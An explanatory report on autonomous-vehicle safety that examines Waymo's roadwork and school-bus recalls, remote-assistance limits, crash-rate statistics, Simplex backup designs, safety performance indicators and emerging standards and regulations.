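Waymo's failures at freeway roadworks had more than one cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 entries into closed lanes. Six were in Phoenix, where the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes these seven to a failure to recognise the roadworks, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. For example, a car that leaves its lane to avoid a slow lorry may treat the cones as the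 smaller danger. The report doesn't give the number of Bay Area entries due to each cause.

The 13 entries occurred on only three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 entries may represent only a few independent failures. Treating them all as independent would make an engineer too confident about the rate.

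In June, Waymo updated the software so that the cars recognised roadworks better, gave them more priority and slowed down when they might be driving through them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says that none of the 11 caused a collision or injury.

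On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into roadworks on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a different freeway. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard". Waymo also stopped its freeway trips in other states and filed a new recall, for which it is still developing a remedy. The June update may have kept cars out of many closures, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it.

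### A fleet that waited for answers

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, individual Waymo cars handled unpowered traffic lights well, but the fleet as a whole did not. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote human to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on one Saturday. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

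A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait half an hour. At 19 requests a minute, almost no cars would wait long.

It was reasonable for any one car to request help, but the danger came from the number of cars doing so at once, which a car's own sensors could not measure. The power cut both disabled the traffic lights and overloaded the people who were supposed to help cars deal with disabled lights. An essay from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. To clear the jam, the operator may need to move particular cars first, which is hard if its system treats every car as independent.

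### School buses and the repair of a known failure

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. Waymo's cars usually stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on while children could still be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's software already included a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the road.

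Both rules were sensible, and the rule against blocking buses had not caused this behaviour before. An improvement to a third part of the software made the two rules conflict. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the same applies to any update, including one to a part that has nothing to do with school buses.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed the school bus. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of another case, and it opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in such events, and they identified the cause that month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars so that the rule against blocking vehicles no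 longer overrode the duty to wait. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. Its bus cameras had recorded 19 violations, and it said five had occurred in November after Waymo announced the update. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the fix.

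*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that, to help, the district also let Waymo test its software on school buses in December. The violations continued in January and reached a total of 24. Tests with real buses can help a car recognise flashing lights and stop arms. But in the failure behind the recall, the cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop for it, so more pictures of buses would not have corrected the mistake.

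A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

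In this case, the car was uncertain, so it stopped and asked for help, as a good onboard assessor should, but the human reply was wrong. The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because it changed which rule took priority, not how the car handled remote answers. Better recognition of stop arms might have prevented it by making the question unnecessary, so the district's help was not pointless.

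A repair removes one cause of a dangerous outcome, but the outcome can have others. Suppose cars illegally pass 20 buses a month, 12 because of the conflict between the rules and 8 for other reasons. A perfect fix for the conflict reduces the total to 8. Engineers who test only the situations that led to the 12 will find no violations and may conclude they have solved the problem.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them, so the fix itself may also have been incomplete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

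That reply carries some weight. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. There were roughly 18 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If citations had continued at even one a fortnight, Waymo would have received about nine, and the chance of none would have been

$$e^{-9}\approx\frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

The rate of citations has therefore almost certainly fallen, provided that the cars still encounter as many camera-equipped buses as before. But a clean record is little evidence of whether the cars will stop for a school bus in an unfamiliar arrangement.

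### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the company's current figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In late 2025, Waymo put the reduction at 91 per cent for crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent for crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

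Waymo calculates these figures itself. Its researchers also led the peer-reviewed version of the comparison, a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers 56.7 million miles. Outsiders have checked parts of it. NPR mentions supportive analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that the cars' crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

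The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, which omit many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. This matters less for serious crashes, where the reported difference is also largest. The 2025 article covers only surface streets, so it doesn't compare the cars with human drivers on freeways, where the failures at roadworks happened. Even 300 million miles are barely enough to show a difference in death rates. Despite these limits, the cars are unlikely to be as dangerous as human drivers overall, because a 95 per cent reduction leaves a lot of room for error.

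A crash rate also leaves out failures that don't result in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus violations behind the 2025 recall or in the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026.

An average can hide poor performance in rare conditions, too. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through roadworks and that a car crashes there 100 times as often as human drivers do on an average mile. This adds

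$$0.0001\times100=0.01$$

or 1 per cent of the human crash rate, to the car's total. A car that would otherwise have 95 per cent fewer crashes still has 94 per cent fewer, even though it is extremely dangerous at roadworks.

A low crash rate does not show that a car recognises when it is about to fail. In this invented example, two fleets each meet 1,000 hazards over a distance on which human drivers would crash 100 times. Neither fleet crashes when it recognises the hazard in time.

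| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards recognised in time | 990 | 500 |
| Hazards not recognised | 10 | 500 |
| Share of unrecognised hazards that end in a crash | 50% | 1% |
| Crashes | 5 | 5 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% | 95% |

Fleet B fails to recognise half of all hazards, and its good record is due to luck and to other people, such as road workers who jump aside. If it moves to faster roads, where 5 per cent of unrecognised hazards end in a crash, it will have 25 crashes instead of 5. To tell the two fleets apart, an investigator would need to know how often each car slowed down, stopped or requested help before a failure, but crash statistics don't include that.

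### Failures that nobody recorded

A failure can appear in an official record only if somebody notices it. Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the video from Atlanta prompted a federal investigation. If a car had passed a bus without a camera on a quiet street, there would probably have been no citation or news report. In 2025, NHTSA told Waymo that, given how far its cars had driven, "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

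Companies may also leave details out of their crash reports. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for this omission.

Even an honest company will find some types of failure more easily than others. If a car recognises water and drives on, its log records the water, and engineers can search for every similar case. This search will not find cases where a car failed to recognise water but got through, because those logs look like ordinary drives. The recall reports may therefore understate the share of hazards that cars miss altogether, compared with those they recognise but misjudge.

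Investigators can estimate some of the missing cases by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that bus cameras record 20 violations, a company's own monitoring finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The company found half of the violations that the cameras recorded. If it also found half of all violations, the total is

$$\frac{20\times15}{10}=30$$

The two lists together contain 25 different violations, so about five are on neither.

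The estimate is right only if violations on one list are no more likely than other violations to appear on the second. A near miss with a child is more likely to attract everyone's attention, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. The method also can't count events that had no chance of appearing on either list, such as drives over a hollow culvert while the road still held.

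## How can a system be protected against hazards its risk estimate omits?

Designers can protect a vehicle or robot against hazards its risk estimate omits by limiting the possible harm in advance or by adding a safeguard. Limits such as a lower speed help even if nothing on board recognises the hazard. A safeguard can help if it needs to recognise less than the onboard risk assessor does, as a lidar check for solid objects does, or if it brings in outside knowledge, such as a remote human's. When a hazard such as a hollow culvert gives no signal at all, only limits set in advance help until someone outside the vehicle discovers it.

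### Precautions that need no detection

A car's stopping distance depends on its speed $v$, the delay $t$ before the brakes engage and the braking rate $a$:

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs about 26 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it needs about 13. Cutting the speed by a third therefore halves the stopping distance, whatever the obstacle is. If something comes into view 13.4 metres ahead, the slower car stops just short of it, while the faster one hits it at about 12 metres per second.

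The car can brake only if it detects the obstacle. If it doesn't, the lower speed still reduces the energy of the impact to 44 per cent of what it would be at the higher speed. The calculation also assumes a certain level of road grip. On ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared, the slower car needs 55 metres to stop.

Wider margins gain time in the same way. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van at 2 metres per second as a car passes at 10 metres per second. If the car's path is one metre from the van, the child reaches it in half a second, before the brakes have engaged. If the path is 2.5 metres away, the child needs 1.25 seconds, and by then the car has slowed to 5.5 metres per second.

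Designers can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example by keeping cars off freeways or off roads that flood. A limit set by a map, calendar or weather forecast needs no onboard detection, but it is harder to enforce when conditions change during a trip. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of sudden torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast. The car then has to recognise that it has left its ODD and respond safely, and they consider recognising this harder than stopping afterwards.

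Physical protection doesn't depend on software. A fence can keep children off a road, and a robot arm with padding and a weak motor can't crush a hand, whatever its software outputs.

All of these measures have drawbacks on every trip, including the vast majority with no hidden hazard. For example, slowing from 15 metres per second to 10 lengthens a 10-kilometre journey from 11 minutes to 17. Designers therefore look for safeguards that act only when needed, which require some signal to trigger them.

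### A simple backup that can take over

Sensors that work on different physical principles rarely fail for the same reason. A photograph of a road pasted on a wall can fool a camera, but lidar measures the distance to the wall. But the extra signal helps only if the driving software uses it. TransFuser++, for example, has lidar but did not reliably stop for such walls.

An arrangement called Simplex can give the second sensor its own route to the brakes. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to be simple enough to verify and able to maintain or restore safety, for instance by braking to a stop.

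The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. If the backup needs 13 metres to stop, switching 10 metres before an obstacle is too late. Engineers therefore certify a region of states from which the backup can always recover, and the learned controller may operate only inside it. A cautious estimate of this region restricts the learned controller more than safety requires, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their mobile robot adapts the region to its current context and can choose among several backups. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

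Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a backup for perception. A conventional algorithm groups lidar points into solid objects without classifying them, and the car brakes if the learned software has missed one in its way. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y\geq kx+b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The guarantee sets a top speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The table uses invented values of $k=0.02$ and $b=0.1$ metres, with the delay and braking rate from the stopping-distance example.

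| Height of obstacle | Detection guaranteed within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 5 m | 19 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 1 m | 45 m | 74 km/h |

This backup would stop for a sofa even though it has no class for sofas. With these values, its guarantee doesn't cover obstacles lower than 10 centimetres or holes in the road. It also can't recognise that an officer's hand signal means "stop", because it detects only that objects exist.

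An earlier version of the system could only brake to a full stop, and it treated every obstacle in its field of view as being in the car's lane. The new version first passes the obstacle's position to the driving software and requests another path. It brakes only if that path is also unsafe. It also uses the lane markings detected by the learned software, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane and ignores the rest.

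Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on a learned one in this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds as long as the lane detector works and neither detector feeds into the other. If both detectors fail, the new version gives less protection than the old one. For example, if each fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading at every step, the risk of unsafe behaviour is 75 per cent with no backup, 50 per cent with the old version and 62.5 per cent with the new one. Both detectors can fail together even when neither feeds into the other. In the simulated car, one network produces both outputs, and glare could make both wrong.

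The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. Bansal and colleagues say the assumption about obstacles suits motorways with a barrier between the two directions, but that crossing road users remain an open problem.

### Asking a remote human

When a driverless taxi meets something it can't resolve, it can ask a remote assistant, who usually gives advice or approval rather than steering the car. Koopman argues that such taxis are not yet viable without this help outside tightly limited conditions, and that it is safe only if four conditions hold:

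1. The car must know when to ask. Learned software tends to be overconfident in just the situations it was not trained for, and Koopman considers this problem far from solved.
2. The assistant must understand the scene. A live picture may not be enough, because the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or somebody may be lying under it.
3. The assistant must have the time and the means to act. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
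4. The assistant's mistakes must be rare, since the car often can't catch them. A car that asks for the colour of a traffic light has no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

The first condition limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a fleet meets 100 hazards its software can't handle, the cars ask for help with 60, and the assistants resolve 95 per cent of those. That resolves 57 hazards and leaves 43. Perfect assistants would raise the total resolved only to 60, while cars that always asked for help would raise it to 95 with the original assistants.

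The third condition restricts remote help mostly to cars that have already stopped or slowed. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 150 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to answer a simple question. The delays during San Francisco's power cut showed that this condition can fail for a whole fleet at once, and Koopman urges companies to plan staffing for such surges in demand.

Outsiders can't check how well remote assistance works. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote assistants. Markey (2026) reports that all of them refused to disclose how often the assistants step in, and that their standards for staff qualifications and connection delays varied. Even with those figures, outsiders would not know how often a car should have asked for help but did not. To estimate that, a company would have to review a random sample of drives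 in which the car made no request.

People outside the car can also warn it without waiting for a request. Since July 2026, California has required operators to direct their cars out of an area, or keep them away from it, within two minutes of an electronic message from emergency officials. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes this rule and a new law, SB 1246, whose main requirements start in July 2028. Operators will then need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, and local technicians who can move or tow a stranded car. A car that receives the boundary of a fire scene can avoid it without recognising smoke, but only if someone has reported the fire.

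### Learning after deployment

Some hazards become apparent only once cars are on the road. To find them before they cause a serious crash, a company can use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the assumptions in its safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

Suppose a company assumes in its safety case that its cars ask for help at 99 per cent of the lane closures they can't interpret. Reviewers check 300 such closures and find nine at which the car didn't ask. If the assumption were true, they would expect three, and the chance of nine or more would be less than 1 in 200. The company should then stop relying on the assumption, even if nobody has been hurt and it doesn't yet know why the cars failed to ask.

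Indicators can record harm that has occurred or signs that usually precede it. A European Commission working paper, as summarised on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, tested two warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision did so with 0.832. Like other near-miss measures, these signs help only with crashes that develop through shrinking gaps.

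Companies also need to collect and act on near misses. Koopman argues that they should fix a dangerous situation the first time they see it, because aviation didn't become safe by waiting for planes to crash. American reporting rules let companies decide whether to report most near misses. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. The order therefore doesn't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anybody.

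Once a company understands a hazard, it can warn or update every car in its fleet, whereas what a human driver learns mostly stays with that driver. The harm done in the meantime depends on how quickly the company acts. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and encounters a newly discovered hazard once every million miles. If a software fix takes four weeks, the fleet will encounter the hazard about 16 more times. A ban on driving where the hazard occurs could take effect the same day. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that, in severe cases, a good safety culture requires the ability to ground the whole fleet until engineers have dealt with the problem.

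The fix may also fail. Koopman suspects that this is more likely when a single network does everything from interpreting images to steering, because engineers then struggle to work out which training data would correct the fault. Koopman acknowledges that this is speculation, but it is a reason to keep a temporary restriction until the indicators show that the fix has worked.

### What standards and regulators require

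ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can reach this point before they release the car. They may not be able to do so if there is a heavy tail of rare hazards. The standard allows for later improvements, but treats them as additions to a car that is already safe enough.

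UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, allows for considerable uncertainty at release. It requires safety performance indicators and a process for acting on the results. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, does not require this, and that carmakers usually judge each hazard separately.

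Hazards that are each within a limit can still add up to a large risk. Suppose a car has 1,000 hazards, each of which causes one death per 10 billion miles. A limit on individual hazards might allow all of them, but together they cause one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The sum still omits hazards that nobody has listed, so UL 4600 also needs the indicators.

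Regulators are adopting a similar approach. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars continuously after release and show that the cars drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that each manufacturer must present a safety case showing that any residual risk is not unreasonable. The draft sets no numerical limit for that risk.

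The rules take two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which each country decides whether to adopt. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which sets conditions for vehicle approvals that participating countries can mutually recognise. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it was not yet in force in early December.

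The European Union's approval rules already require manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a human is supposed to take over from the software but doesn't, the car must bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

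The United States has no binding federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA has started work on one and is updating its voluntary guidance, with public comments open until July 2027. It has withdrawn its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For now, it acts mainly through crash reports, investigations and recalls, which come after a car is on the road.

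### Can a car resolve the uncertainty while it drives?

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining uncertainty a car can resolve for itself. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system in operation could resolve many of the unknowns left at design time. Engineers would equip the system to assess the current risk and its own abilities, much as a human driver does, instead of designing for the worst case. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) adds that conservative assumptions often make autonomous vehicles perform poorly.

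Their case is strong when the designers can identify what they are uncertain about. For example, they can't know in advance whether a road will be wet on a particular day, but a car can often find out. Suppose it can see 20 metres ahead and brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. A car that always assumes the road is wet can drive at 10.8 metres per second, while one that has established that the road is dry can drive at 12.8 and still stop in time.

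Koopman and Widen consider it too narrow to define safety as the control of identified hazards, because an open road will always produce hazards that nobody has identified. *ReSonAte* (2021) can't add such hazards to its risk formula. Like the parking system's assessor, it updates its estimates from live information but starts from hazard models that designers drew up beforehand.

Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, with acceptable risk as only one of them. For example, a car would have to clear the lane for a fire engine with its siren on, even if its software calculated no risk of a collision. This rule protects people in a burning building, who are not included in a collision estimate. A constraint can therefore cover harms that the risk estimate omits, but only if the system detects the situation where it applies, in this case an approaching fire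 engine.

The two positions conflict most when a low risk estimate would let a car drop a precaution. Suppose designers limit a car to 10 metres per second beside parked vans, and the assessor then rates the street as safe. If the car speeds up to 15 metres per second, a child the assessor missed is in more danger than under the fixed limit. Relaxing a precaution is reasonable when the car has measured the quantity the precaution was based on, such as the road's grip, but much harder to justify when the car has merely failed to detect a danger.

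Schneider and colleagues also recommend layers of protection, in which the last layer can be simple and easy to verify, and the more complex layers ideally make it unnecessary. The last layer could be a fixed speed limit or a Simplex backup that operates regardless of the online risk estimate.

### When caution is dangerous

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can create another hazard. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco recorded at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but blocking a fire engine puts people far from the car at risk. In another incident, taxis lost their connection and blocked streets after a concert elsewhere in the city overloaded the mobile network.

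The problem has persisted. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, published in July 2026, describes a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Some cars blocked ambulances, but others were not cautious enough and drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as rejecting the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

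A sudden stop also endangers the people behind. Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and another driver is following 25 metres behind at the same speed. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so needs about 90 metres to stop. If the first car brakes at the same rate, it stops after 52 metres, so the second driver has only 77 metres and hits it. If the first car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops after 156 metres, and the second driver can stop well short of it.

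Emergency stops are dangerous, and a car can brake gently only if it starts early, so it should take precautions in advance. A car that drives slowly past parked vans will need fewer sudden stops there. But driving at 36 km/h on a motorway would be dangerous. If a car can't travel safely at the speed of the other traffic, designers should exclude motorways from its operational design domain (ODD).

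A car that has to stop should leave the traffic lane first if possible, and the operator needs a way to move it afterwards. From July 2028, SB 1246 will allow Californian cities and counties to seek up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. The UN rules leave more questions unresolved. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper on open questions about these stops, including how to assess their risk and what a car must do once it has stopped.
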